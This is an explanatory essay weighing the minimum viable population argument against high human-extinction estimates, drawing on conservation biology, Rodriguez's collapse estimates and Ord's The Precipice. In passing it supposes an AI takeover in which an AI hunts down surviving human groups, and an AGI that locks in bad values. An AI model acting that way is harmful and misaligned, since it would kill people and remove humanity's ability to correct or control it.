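# The minimum viable population argument against high extinction-risk estimates

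## The argument and the meaning of "minimum viable population"

The minimum viable population argument is a reason to doubt high estimates of the risk of human extinction. Conservation biologists use the term minimum viable population, or MVP, for the smallest population with a stated chance of persisting for a stated time. Proponents of the argument think the human MVP is so small that almost no disaster would push the species below it. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000.

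In steps, the argument runs:

1. A small population is enough for the species to continue.
2. After a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, some survivors would last.
3. No ordinary catastrophe reaches every group of people on Earth.
4. So most catastrophes, including some that kill almost everybody, would not cause human extinction.

The word "ordinary" in premise 3 allows an exception that many people make for AI takeover, where the AI that caused the deaths might also search for survivors.

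The argument's conclusion is only about human extinction, meaning the death of every human being. Civilizational collapse is a much less extreme outcome. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, uses the term for a near-total failure of the world's food, water, power and governance systems, all at once and for more than six months. An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would cause that, but so would a collapse from which nobody ever recovered, or a permanent worldwide tyranny over 8 billion living people. Someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% may therefore put the chance of extinction lower, and the argument can reduce only the part of the 10% that comes from extinction.

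On premise 1, Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people and says this sets a "high bar" for extinction. But biologists who study endangered animals usually set the minimum considerably higher.

### How biologists arrive at a number

The ecologist Mark Shaffer gave "minimum viable population" (MVP) its classic definition in 1981. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) report in *Minimum viable populations* that he defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of still existing after 1,000 years, despite natural catastrophes and chance variation in births and deaths, the environment and genes. Shaffer chose the 99% and the 1,000 years "tentatively and arbitrarily", and later biologists mostly settled on 95% over 50 to 100 years. An MVP is incomplete without its probability and time span, because the choice matters a lot. Traill, Brook and colleagues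 (2010) show in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* that the median MVP rises by many thousands of animals as the time span increases from 10 years to 1,000.

Most published minimum viable population (MVP) figures come from simulations. The modeller uses field data to estimate a species' average birth and death rates and how much they vary from year to year. A computer then simulates the population over time, with random births and deaths and occasional catastrophes. More detailed models also lower survival rates as inbreeding increases. The modeller runs the simulation many times from each of several starting sizes to estimate the probability of survival at each size. The MVP is the smallest starting size from which the population survives in 95% of runs, or 99% under a stricter standard.

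The other way to set a minimum viable population uses genetics. In 1980 Franklin proposed what became the 50/500 rule, which calls for an effective population size of 50 to avoid inbreeding and 500 to keep the ability to evolve. Effective size, written Ne, is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and constant numbers, that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. Ne falls below the head count when sex ratios are uneven, numbers fluctuate or a few parents have most of the offspring. A closed population loses diversity at a rate of 1/(2Ne) per generation, which is 1% at an effective size of 50 and 0.1% at 500. Franklin estimated that at 500, new mutations would replace the diversity lost. In wild animals Ne averages about a tenth of the head count, so 50 and 500 become roughly 500 and 5,000 adults. Flather and colleagues point out that these are targets for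 keeping diversity and have little direct connection with the risk of extinction.

### Five thousand, or no number at all

Traill and colleagues thought the two routes gave similar answers. Franklin's rule gave 5,000 adults. Reed and colleagues (2003) simulated populations of 102 vertebrate species in *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates and factors influencing those estimates* and found a median minimum viable population of 5,816. Traill's 2007 meta-analysis adjusted published estimates for 212 species to a common standard, a 99% chance of persisting for 40 generations, and found a median of 4,169. Traill and colleagues concluded that populations need at least 5,000 adults.

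Flather and colleagues reanalyzed the data and rejected any universal number. Half of the species in Reed's set had field records covering less than two generations, and Reed's group had extrapolated all of them to 40 generations. When Flather and colleagues included the uncertainty from this extrapolation, the bounds for individual species ran from 425 to 54,712, and for 60% of the species the range excluded 5,000. Estimates for a single species varied almost as much. Nine standardized estimates for the grizzly bear ran from 395 to 44,259, and those for the mountain gorilla, a much closer relative of humans, ran from 630 to 11,919. Median estimates also depended on which populations were included. In a set of 1,198 populations, keeping only those with fairly stable numbers cut the median from 1,181 to 355.

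Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable population size*, replied for Traill's side that they had never claimed a magic number, and that a rough rule is better than none when most threatened species lack the data to be modelled individually. They also noted that Flather and colleagues had conceded that long-term persistence probably takes several populations totalling thousands of individuals rather than hundreds. The two sides therefore disagree much more about whether one figure can serve for every species than about its order of magnitude.

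Neither side was writing about people. Humans live in nearly every climate and can store food, which should lower the number they need, though survivors of a global disaster would have lost much of what makes that possible. Shaffer's definition applies to an *isolated* population, so the animal figures can only be compared with the total number of survivors if those survivors can reach one another. In that case, the figures taken at face value do little to weaken premise 1, since 800,000 survivors are 160 times Traill's 5,000 and nearly 15 times Flather's highest bound. But if the 800,000 live in 8,000 groups of 100 with no contact between them, they make up 8,000 separate populations, each far too small by Traill's standard.

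Rodriguez's number is so much lower mostly because she defines MVP differently. Her MVP is the number of people needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, assuming a sufficient balance of the sexes. Traill's standard is near-certain survival over 40 generations, or about 1,000 years for humans, through droughts, epidemics and bad luck. Rodriguez's range is close to the lower half of the 50/500 rule, since an effective size of 50 corresponds to about 500 people at the animal ratio. A village of 500 could easily meet that genetic threshold and still starve within a few years.

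Premise 1 therefore has two versions. The weaker one, that a few hundred people could carry on the species, is well supported. The MVP literature does not support the stronger one, that a few hundred people left on their own for centuries probably would. The argument may need only the weaker version, provided there are many such groups and their risks of dying out are independent.

### What founder populations show

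A population that drops below its MVP is not doomed, on either meaning of the term. It can fall short of a 99% chance of survival and still be likely to survive. Traill and colleagues reckon that a species managed at a few hundred individuals or fewer has about even odds of surviving a century, which is poor conservation but far from certain extinction.

Rodriguez's example is the Ashkenazi Jews, who number about 10 million. By the estimate she cites, they descend from 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Later genetic work gives larger numbers. Waldman, Backenroth and colleagues (2022), in *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews show that the Ashkenazi founder event*, compared DNA from 33 people buried in the medieval Jewish cemetery at Erfurt with the genomes of living Ashkenazi Jews. If the ancestors formed one population, its size during the bottleneck was about 1,563 for some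 20 generations. That model fitted the medieval DNA badly. A model with two groups fitted better, with one group reduced to about 627 for some 22 generations and the other shrinking only at the end.

All of these figures, including the 350, are *effective* sizes. The number of living people was larger, but nobody knows well by how much. At the animal ratio of one to ten, an effective size of 627 would mean more than 6,000 people, although the human ratio could easily be higher and the head count smaller. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim that 350 people are enough. These communities also lived in towns among a much larger population, unlike survivors of a global disaster. The case does show that a population can suffer real genetic harm and still grow enormously. At least 40 single-gene diseases among Ashkenazi Jews come mainly from mutations that the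 founders carried, according to *Analysis of the genetic basis of height in large Jewish nuclear families*.

The Māori settlement of New Zealand fits the argument better, because the estimate is a head count and the settlers were isolated. The estimate comes from archaeology and simulation rather than DNA. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, ran 25,000 simulated settlements at a time and kept the 1% that best matched the radiocarbon-dated sites and the estimated population in 1769. The best fit had 517 founders (range 435 to 582) arriving around 1244 and growing by about 1% a year, to roughly 120,000 by 1769. The simulations only tried founding groups of 200 to 600, so they cannot rule out a larger one. Still, at 1% a year a population takes about 230 years to grow from 517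 to 5,000, so on this reconstruction the Māori survived for more than two centuries below Traill's threshold.

They did have advantages, since they brought crops and seamanship to a large, habitable country with nobody else in it, and no catastrophe had just wrecked the climate.

*On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey, 2005) estimates that the effective founding population of the Americas was fewer than 80, though it uses only nine stretches of DNA. All such cases are successes, because a band of 500 that died out left no descendants for geneticists to sample. Founder populations therefore show that a few hundred people can be enough, but they can't be used to estimate how often groups of that size survive.

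### Dangers other than inbreeding

Lande (1988) argued in *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* that demography (births and deaths) is usually a more immediate concern than genetics in setting minimum sizes for wild populations. Discussions of the smallest workable human population focus mostly on genetic diversity, and may therefore give it too much attention.

Part of that concern is luck in individual births and deaths. In a group of 20, a run of baby boys or a few deaths in childbirth can lead to extinction. This kind of luck matters less as numbers rise, and the US National Academies estimate that it stops mattering much at about 100 individuals. Larger numbers give less protection against a failed harvest or an epidemic, which lowers everyone's chances in the same year, so a group of 1,000 in one valley is not ten times safer than a group of 100. Very small groups can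 also lose the benefits of cooperation, which further reduces fertility and survival. Biologists call this an Allee effect.

Humans survive on knowledge that someone has to remember and teach, a weakness that simulations of bears leave out. Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 fit, well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there as the local Inuit did, not for any genetic reason. A small group can lose a skill when the two or three people who have it die, and may not get another chance to learn it.

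Rodriguez argues that her estimates of extinction risk are upper bounds because a population can survive falling below the genetic minimum. This is a fair point about genetic risk, but the true extinction risk could still be higher than her estimates if she has underestimated the danger from drought, disease or lost skills.

Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues would resist playing down genetics, and they complain that Flather and colleagues sidestepped the evidence that inbreeding matters for extinction. The effects of inbreeding are easy to miss because they arrive late. Most harmful recessive mutations stay hidden in a large population, because a person with one copy is healthy, but in a small population more children inherit two copies. In *Genomic erosion in the assessment of species' extinction risk and recovery potential*, van Oosterhout, Speak and colleagues (2026) simulated sudden crashes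 and found that the expressed damage rose sharply over the first 10 to 20 generations. Diversity kept falling for several generations after the numbers had recovered, a lag that geneticists call drift debt. The pink pigeon of Mauritius fell to an effective size of about 12 in the 1990s and has since climbed to nearly 500. In the paper's model, it still carries about 88% of the excess harmful variation it built up after the crash.

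A bottleneck of twelve is much more severe than any of the human cases above. Scattered groups of human survivors would also carry different parts of the original genetic diversity, and a little intermarriage would bring some of it back together. Van Oosterhout and colleagues say that genetic erosion is rarely the sole cause of an extinction and is most harmful alongside other pressures, late in a decline. Ten to 20 human generations is 250 to 500 years. Inbreeding could harm the survivors' distant descendants, but whether there are any descendants depends first on food, disease and luck in the early decades.

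## Would scattered survivors last? Luisa Rodriguez's estimates

Premise 2 holds that some survivors of a near-total catastrophe would last. Rodriguez wrote her 2020 post to test a claim close to this one. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and the Forethought Foundation funded the research. Wiblin and Harris (2021) introduce her in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on the question.

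Rodriguez asked how likely it is that a collapse of civilization would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She did not estimate how likely such a collapse is, and she set aside any second catastrophe and the possibility that humanity stagnates for centuries and then dies out.

Rodriguez relied on expert interviews, reading, and rough calculations that she says rest on "particularly poor sources". The times she lists for each topic total between 13 and 23 hours, including five to ten on survival without modern food, water and power, one on whether scattered groups would find one another, and one on whether they would survive droughts, storms and disease. She calls the post a first step, and her probabilities are best read as informed guesses.

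### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez describes three catastrophes by the damage they do and says in words how likely each is to lead to extinction. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) quotes the probability range she attached to each phrase.

| Case | Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Verdict on extinction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely | Under 0.01% |
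| 2 | 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, nuclear winter | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely | 10–30% |

Rodriguez's example for Case 1 is a pandemic. She doubts that civilization would collapse with 4 billion people alive and the roads and power lines intact, but she assumes a collapse anyway. She then expects the survivors to fight over stored food until 10 to 100 million remain. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she estimates that more than 50 million of them would survive with the land, skills and supplies to continue.

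Case 2 is a large nuclear war. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5–10°C in the Southern, so farming could continue in Australia and New Zealand and possibly in parts of South America and Central Africa. The cold would last ten years at most. For fallout, she starts from a 1983 estimate that a war of 10,000 megatons would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal to adults. Scaling that estimate to the roughly 2,500 megatons now in US and Russian arsenals gives 7.5%. Her best guess is that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive.

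Case 3 adds biological weapons. Rodriguez expects hundreds of thousands of people to survive the first years, and natural shocks to reduce them to tens of thousands over the following decades. Near the end of this case, she calls extinction "fairly likely, though far from guaranteed". A commenter asked whether this was a mistake. It almost certainly is, because the phrase she uses in both her summary and her closing judgement is "fairly unlikely". She writes that the extra obstacles in Case 3 raise her Case 2 estimate by only 10–20%. If she means percentage points, her Case 3 estimate is 11–30%, which fits the range in the table.

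She puts the tipping point, where extinction becomes more likely than survival, between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even with no damage to infrastructure or climate. That leaves a thin margin in Case 3, because she expects the 800,000 survivors to dwindle to tens of thousands. Her guesses are still compatible, because by then those survivors would have had decades of practice at feeding themselves, unlike 80,000 people who had just lost everything.

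### Supplies, uneven damage and distance

Most people alive today could not feed themselves from the land and would need time to learn. Rodriguez borrows the term "grace period" from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* for the time when survivors can live on what is left in shops, grain stores and fuel tanks. Its length depends on how many people share these supplies. With billions alive, she estimates several months to a year. This is hard to reconcile with her interview with Wiblin and Harris, where she estimated only a week or two if half the population died and everyone left shared the food equally. The discrepancy hardly matters if only 800,000 people survive. They would have enough of even the scarcest supplies for 50 years, so spoilage would set the limit, and she expects the grace period to last from several years to decades.

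Survivors would also have books. Rodriguez listed the facts that would have saved several lost expeditions, including the Franklin expedition, and found nearly all of them, or a close substitute, in the *SAS Survival Handbook*. This is somewhat reassuring, though someone who has read how to find a seal's breathing hole might still fail to catch the seal. In the interview, she describes a small population of Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats and were then stuck where they were.

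Rodriguez is optimistic largely because she thinks nearly all realistic catastrophes would spare some regions, though one that hit everywhere equally hard could kill everyone. New Zealand, Tasmania, the Pacific islands and Chile come up in the interview as places where people could fish or farm through a nuclear winter. If 1% of humanity lives somewhere mostly unaffected, the species' survival does not depend on the other 99%.

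Distance is a bigger problem in Case 3, because 800,000 people might live in 80,000 bands of ten, each far below any minimum viable population. Rodriguez worked out how much land a band would have to search to meet another. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so each band would have roughly 1,900 square kilometres, somewhat less than the English county of Oxfordshire. Groups of 100 would have about 18,600 each, the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She assumes that people are spread evenly and are all looking for others, and she ignores mountains and seas. But survivors would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could light beacons or build radios. She also assumes they would have cars, and thinks petrol would keep for about five years, although a commenter puts it at three to six months.

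The groups might prefer to avoid one another, especially after a plague. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid contact for a generation. Inbreeding does its damage slowly, so they could wait a while before mixing. Isolation would protect them at first, because visitors who bring new genes can also bring the disease.

### The arithmetic of many groups

Rodriguez uses a short calculation to check how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Take *n* survivor groups, each living together and cut off from the others, and let each die out with probability *p*. If the groups are independent, so that one group's dying out does not change the chance that another does, then all of them die out with probability *p^n*. For 800,000 survivors, Rodriguez gets these results:

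| Groups | People in each | Chance that a group dies out (*p*) | Chance of extinction (*p^n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 99% | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 90% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers a 99% chance of dying out too pessimistic for a group of 10,000 survivors. She puts the chance at no more than 90% for a group that size and 80% for a group of 100,000.

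The results are very sensitive to *p* when there are many groups. With 80 groups, lowering *p* from 99% to 90% makes extinction about 2,000 times less likely. Eight large groups are far more likely to all die out than 80 small ones, even though each large group is safer. Ten independent groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance of dying out, would all die out 35% of the time, but Rodriguez allows up to an 80% chance for a single group of 100,000. That is reasonable if the 100,000 live close together, because one epidemic or failed harvest could affect them all. Nearly all the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 17% therefore comes from how closely people's fates are linked.

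Rodriguez says her estimates would be too low if the groups' fates were correlated. She thinks independence is a fairly safe assumption in Case 3, where survivors would be far apart and rarely travel, but she names several things that could affect every group: a nuclear winter, very large natural disasters, and the shock and distrust of people who have watched almost everyone die. She also worries that all the survivors could end up in one small region, such as part of Australia.

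A simple extension, which is an illustration and not part of Rodriguez's post, shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a probability *q* of a common cause, a single event or condition that destroys all the groups together. If it does not happen, the groups are independent as before. The chance of extinction is then

*q + (1 − q)p^n*

With *q* at 5%, *p* at 90% and 80 groups, this comes to 5.02%. The common cause accounts for 5 percentage points and independent failures for the other 0.02. Doubling the number of groups to 160 would barely change the total, while halving *q* would roughly halve it. Once there are dozens of groups, the argument depends mostly on whether anything, such as an AI that hunted survivors, could reach all of them.

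Not knowing *p* has a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks *p* is equally likely to be 90% or 99%, and is the same for all 80 groups because it depends on how hard life after a collapse turns out to be. The chance of extinction is then the average of 0.02% and 45%, or about 22%, whereas putting the average *p* of 94.5% into the formula gives only about 1%. Rodriguez's main doubt about Case 3 is whether she has underestimated the shocks survivors would face. If she has, she has probably done so for many groups at once.

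She seems to allow for this. She expects small, scattered groups in Case 3, and her ceiling of 90% for groups of 10,000 implies a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction. Yet she puts the chance at 10–30%, which is hundreds of times higher. Most of that difference has to come from correlated dangers or from doubt about the calculation. Someone who accepts her estimate should therefore think that a catastrophe as bad as Case 3 could well end the species.

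### Replies on food and war

One commenter on the post thought Rodriguez far too gloomy about Case 1, calling collapse from that cause "nonsensical" and rejecting the idea that 4 billion survivors would shrink to 100 million or fewer. The commenter argued that if half the population dies, the need for food also halves, and survivors can keep the best half of the farmland, oil wells and power plants. Farming is nearer 5% than 10% of the world economy, which leaves plenty of spare workers, and the Black Death did not cut food production per survivor. The commenter added that the world has about a billion cattle, a billion sheep, 700 million pigs and 450 million goats, which could provide hundreds of billions of person-days of food. Each 100 billion person-days would feed 4 billion people for 25 days. Another commenter thought 1–10% too high for Case 2, since 800 million is about the world population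 of 1750 and the yields of some major crops have risen more than sixfold since then.

Another commenter was more pessimistic, expecting that in a pandemic heading towards 50% deaths, workers in vital industries would stay at home and the military could not replace them. If fear of infection then broke society into groups of about 100, people might have to live by hunting and gathering after starving crowds had already eaten much of the wildlife. There is some evidence that workers would stay at home. *Protecting against vital worker shortages in extreme pandemics* reports that during the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak, rice yields in Liberia fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts, largely because workers were afraid of infection. Ebola was deadly but infected relatively few people. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) warns in *Developing contingency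 plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) that absence from work could be catastrophic if a virus were both very deadly and very contagious.

Liberia's losses were far smaller than those in a collapse, and the optimist has the better case on how much food 4 billion people could produce if they kept working. But this makes little difference to the risk of extinction, because Rodriguez already puts that risk below 1 in 10,000 in Case 1, and even a world of hunter-gatherers would contain millions of people.

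War is a more serious gap. Rodriguez expects fighting to fade once there is enough food for everyone left. She thinks later violence could cause extinction only if somebody used weapons of mass destruction, and she doubts that groups who can barely feed themselves could use them. One commenter replied that survivors might regain the ability to use such weapons within months, years or decades, before they rebuilt treaties, stable governments or a balance of power. A milder collapse might be more dangerous in this respect, since more people would still have working weapons. The same commenter doubted that hunger is the main cause of war, and thought that people who had seen billions killed might want revenge. Someone else added that two groups who both want peace can still fight if each fears the other will strike first.

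By the time of her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez was less worried about violence. She said that people usually cooperate after disasters, and pointed to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where some trains were running by about the second day. But the rest of Japan could still send help to those cities, and survivors of a global collapse could not expect any, as Rodriguez points out in her own post.

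Because the groups would be far apart, a later nuclear war would probably leave some of them alive. But it would strike people already weakened by the first catastrophe, and its effects on the climate could harm even distant groups. Rodriguez excluded second catastrophes, so her estimates leave out part of this danger, though the commenter found it unclear whether a war during the collapse counts as one. Her 10–30% for Case 3 is therefore not an estimate of the total chance that such a disaster eventually leads to extinction.

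### Survival and recovery

Survivors who never rebuilt would have escaped extinction but not existential catastrophe. In the interview, Rodriguez guessed that survivors would regain modern technology within a couple of thousand years at the longest, since they would know it was possible and have old machines to take apart. The population could recover sooner. After Case 3 it would have to grow 10,000-fold, which would take roughly 420 years at 2.2% a year, the record rate of the 1960s, or 960 years at the rate of early farming societies. She thought natural disasters were unlikely to end the species in that time, because humans had already lasted at least 100,000 years without modern technology.

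She has since become less confident. The title of her 2022 follow-up post on technological stagnation includes the words "outdated research", and she now thinks its conclusions were too optimistic. Humanity might also have to recover more than once, because a rebuilt civilization could collapse again. Each attempt would start with fewer easily accessible deposits of coal, oil and phosphate. If humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, independently, its chance of recovering from five in a row would be only 59%.

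Technology could also come back without good government. *Odds of recovering values after collapse*, a 2022 EA Forum post, separates the likelihood that technology recovers after a collapse from the likelihood that good political systems and values recover if technology does. The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead have both argued that a catastrophe would probably leave the world with worse values. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, thinks they are too confident. The places most likely to escape a nuclear winter, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. OscarD also had an AI model compile a list of 74 historical civilizations and found about four independent origins of democracy, so a few dozen separate societies might well produce another. Democracies may then grow faster than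 their rivals and spread.

OscarD calls the historical count weak evidence and agrees with MacAskill that the new world would probably be less democratic than today's. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a running review of research on societal collapse, gives some support to the hopeful side. It reports that more participatory societies tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. But those societies still had neighbours and working institutions, so the finding may not apply to a worldwide collapse.

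In a reply to OscarD, David Denkenberger, whom Rodriguez had consulted as director of ALLFED, described two ways that a temporary decline could become permanent. A single totalitarian government might take over a weakened world more easily and never fall. Or people might build artificial general intelligence while their values were still worse than today's, and the AI could then keep those values in place.

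## The Precipice and the catastrophes that could reach every group

According to premise 3, no ordinary catastrophe reaches every group of people on Earth. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is the best-known book on the catastrophes that might. Ord accepts much of the minimum viable population argument, but he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6.

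The highest figures Ord cites for a human MVP are around 7,000, and he seems to mean the number needed for genetic diversity. In an extract from the book, reposted as *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), he notes that humans live in a wider range of places than any other mammal. A disease that killed everyone would have to thrive in all those places, and also reach uncontacted tribes, Antarctic researchers and the crews of nuclear submarines. He adds that most people lived in isolated populations for most of the past 10,000 years, but no longer do.

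For nuclear winter, Ord points to New Zealand and south-east Australia, which are unlikely to be targeted and whose coasts would escape the worst of the cold. He finds it hard to see why they would not survive "with most of their technology (and institutions) intact".

Ord is more cautious about recovery from a global collapse. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), he said that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%, with very little evidence to go on. He finds 10% hard to believe, since civilization arose independently more than five times. Wiblin replied that there has been only one industrial revolution.

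### Why the total is still 1 in 6

Ord's main estimates for the next hundred years are:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
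| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| AI with aims that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

People often misread these estimates as chances of extinction. Wiblin introduced them that way in the interview, and Ord answered that the 1 in 6 also covers an irrevocable collapse of civilization and similar losses. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thinks even that range is surprisingly precise for such a subject.

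Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war depends heavily on the survival argument. He multiplies a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential, which gives 0.1%. If he thought every full-scale war would do so, his estimate would be 5%, or 50 times higher. He reasons similarly about climate change, where he looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and found that substantial areas would still be habitable. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore comes mainly from the possibility that the models leave something out.

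But nuclear war and climate change together add only about 0.2 percentage points to a total of nearly 17%. Almost all the rest comes from AI, engineered pandemics, and the categories of unforeseen and other risks. The survival argument has less effect on these. Ord's AI figure is for humanity losing control of its future, whether or not anyone survives, and his "other" category includes lasting dystopias. Even if a reader became certain that an engineered pandemic would leave enough survivors to recover fully, Ord's total would fall by only about 3 percentage points.

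Ord updated his view of the risks in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thinks climate risk has fallen, partly because emissions are well below the worst scenario. Climate scientists have also narrowed the range of warming they consider likely if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026 with no further renewal possible, and he expected stockpiles to grow.

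### Refuges

A refuge is a place whose isolation or supplies could protect people from a global catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson discussed refuges early on in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008). He noted that for some kinds of disaster, such as wars, a few extreme events may account for most of the expected deaths. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, an event slightly worse than one that killed nearly everybody would kill the rest too. Hanson therefore suggested building refuges to make vulnerability vary more, so that some people would survive much worse events. He thought that about 100 people might be enough, and that it could make sense to choose people who already live by foraging or subsistence farming, because they would have the survival skills that the Franklin expedition lacked despite its supplies.

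The argument from refuges can go too far. *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low*, a post on the EA Forum, puts the known risk from everything except AI below 0.01% this century. Its author reasons that humanity would need only one woman in a bunker with food and a large store of sperm. But a single accident or illness could kill her, and her children would be too young to help grow food for years. A commenter replied that one woman would not be enough, and quoted Lewis Dartnell's estimate of a few hundred people.

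Some of Ord's isolated groups would also make poor refuges. A submarine carries food for only a few months, and Antarctic stations depend on deliveries. Uncontacted tribes feed themselves and would hardly be affected by the end of world trade, but they are small and would have little immunity to a disease that reached them.

Supplies and isolation protect people only for a limited time. A danger that lasts longer than the food in a bunker can kill the people inside even if it never gets in. A catastrophe that ended the species would therefore have to reach remote places and either last or keep coming back.

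### Nuclear winter and larger arsenals

A nuclear winter would kill everyone only if farming and fishing failed even on the mildest southern coasts, for longer than anyone's food stores lasted. Current models do not predict this. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, which would leave about 3 billion alive. Other modellers expect much less soot and a milder winter. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties at nearly every step, beginning with how much material would burn.

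Specialists' views persuaded Ord most. Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, thought it could cause extinction, but Ord says the people now working on it do not see how it would. He still said, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode on *The Precipice* (2020), that he was only guessing that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war.

Several people think Ord is too hopeful about New Zealand. In *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, MichaelA lists things that could make the country collapse, including perhaps a billion people trying to get in, attacks by desperate governments and the sudden end of trade. Boyd and Wilson, who study islands as refuges, find that some could probably grow enough food for their people in a nuclear winter, but warn that losing trade could still deindustrialize them. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel,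 and without diesel and imported fertiliser its farms would produce much less. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre also questions Ord's assumption, though it does not consider radiation a major danger there after a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere. It says nobody has properly updated the country's last big study of the subject, which is about 35 years old.

These are good reasons to doubt that New Zealand would keep its industry and institutions, but much weaker reasons to expect extinction. The country has about 5 million people. If 99.9% of them died, about 5,000 would remain, which is the minimum that Traill and colleagues recommend for animals. Ord's critics mostly give reasons to raise the estimated risk of a collapse that might be permanent, which his 1 in 1,000 estimate also covers.

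Far larger arsenals could change this. Ord says even the fallout from every weapon at the height of the Cold War would not have threatened extinction, but he can imagine a future arms race producing ten or a hundred times as many weapons. A country that expected to lose 99% of its missiles in a first strike might want a hundred times as many. By the rough scaling Rodriguez used, it would take about 13 times the explosive power of today's US and Russian weapons to make all land in the Northern Hemisphere lethal to adults. In practice it would take more, because the fallout from different bombs would overlap.

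For a nuclear war to kill everyone, countries would have to bomb the Southern Hemisphere as well as the Northern, or the fallout or cold in the south would have to be far worse than models of present arsenals suggest. The argument against extinction is therefore fairly strong for a war fought with today's weapons, but weaker over a whole century, because nobody knows how many weapons there will be in 2100.

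### Engineered pandemics

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. Evolution favours diseases that spread, and it favours deadlier ones only when killing the host helps them spread. A person designing a weapon may make a disease deadlier because killing is the goal. Ord attributes little of the risk to accidents in research on natural diseases, because even a somewhat worse version of one would be unlikely to kill everyone. He is more worried about small groups that want to end humanity than about states. Such groups are very rare, but more people gain access to the tools as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use.

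To cause extinction, one or more diseases would have to kill almost everyone they infected, reach communities with hardly any outside contact, and remain a threat to any survivors. No known disease comes close. Some Ebola outbreaks have killed about 90% of those infected, and imported diseases, along with war and conquest, may have killed up to 90% of the people in the Americas. A 90% death rate worldwide would leave 800 million people alive.

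A disease that lives only in humans would also disappear once it had no one left to infect, and people in refuges could then come out. If animals carried it too, the post about non-AI threats suggests wearing protective suits and disinfecting food. That might work for a year or two, but a few hundred people would find it much harder to keep up for generations, especially once the suits wore out.

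Deliberate attack makes the survival of separate groups less independent. A natural disease may miss a remote island by luck, but an attacker who wants no survivors has a reason to target it. But the attacker would also need the ability to reach every group, and defences such as vaccines and early detection improve as biology advances. The case for extinction therefore depends on a combination of skill and motive that nobody has yet shown, and Ord's 1 in 30 is a judgement about whether it will appear in the next hundred years.

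### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a harder case for premise 3. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from one form and their DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and Adamala and colleagues (2024) judged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that it would take at least another decade. They called for a halt to work aimed at creating one.

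They worry that immune systems, which recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, would largely fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might largely fail to attack them too. The bacteria could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Unlike a human virus, they would not need human hosts, so they might still be outside when people in a bunker ran out of food. They could also destroy the crops that survivors would need.

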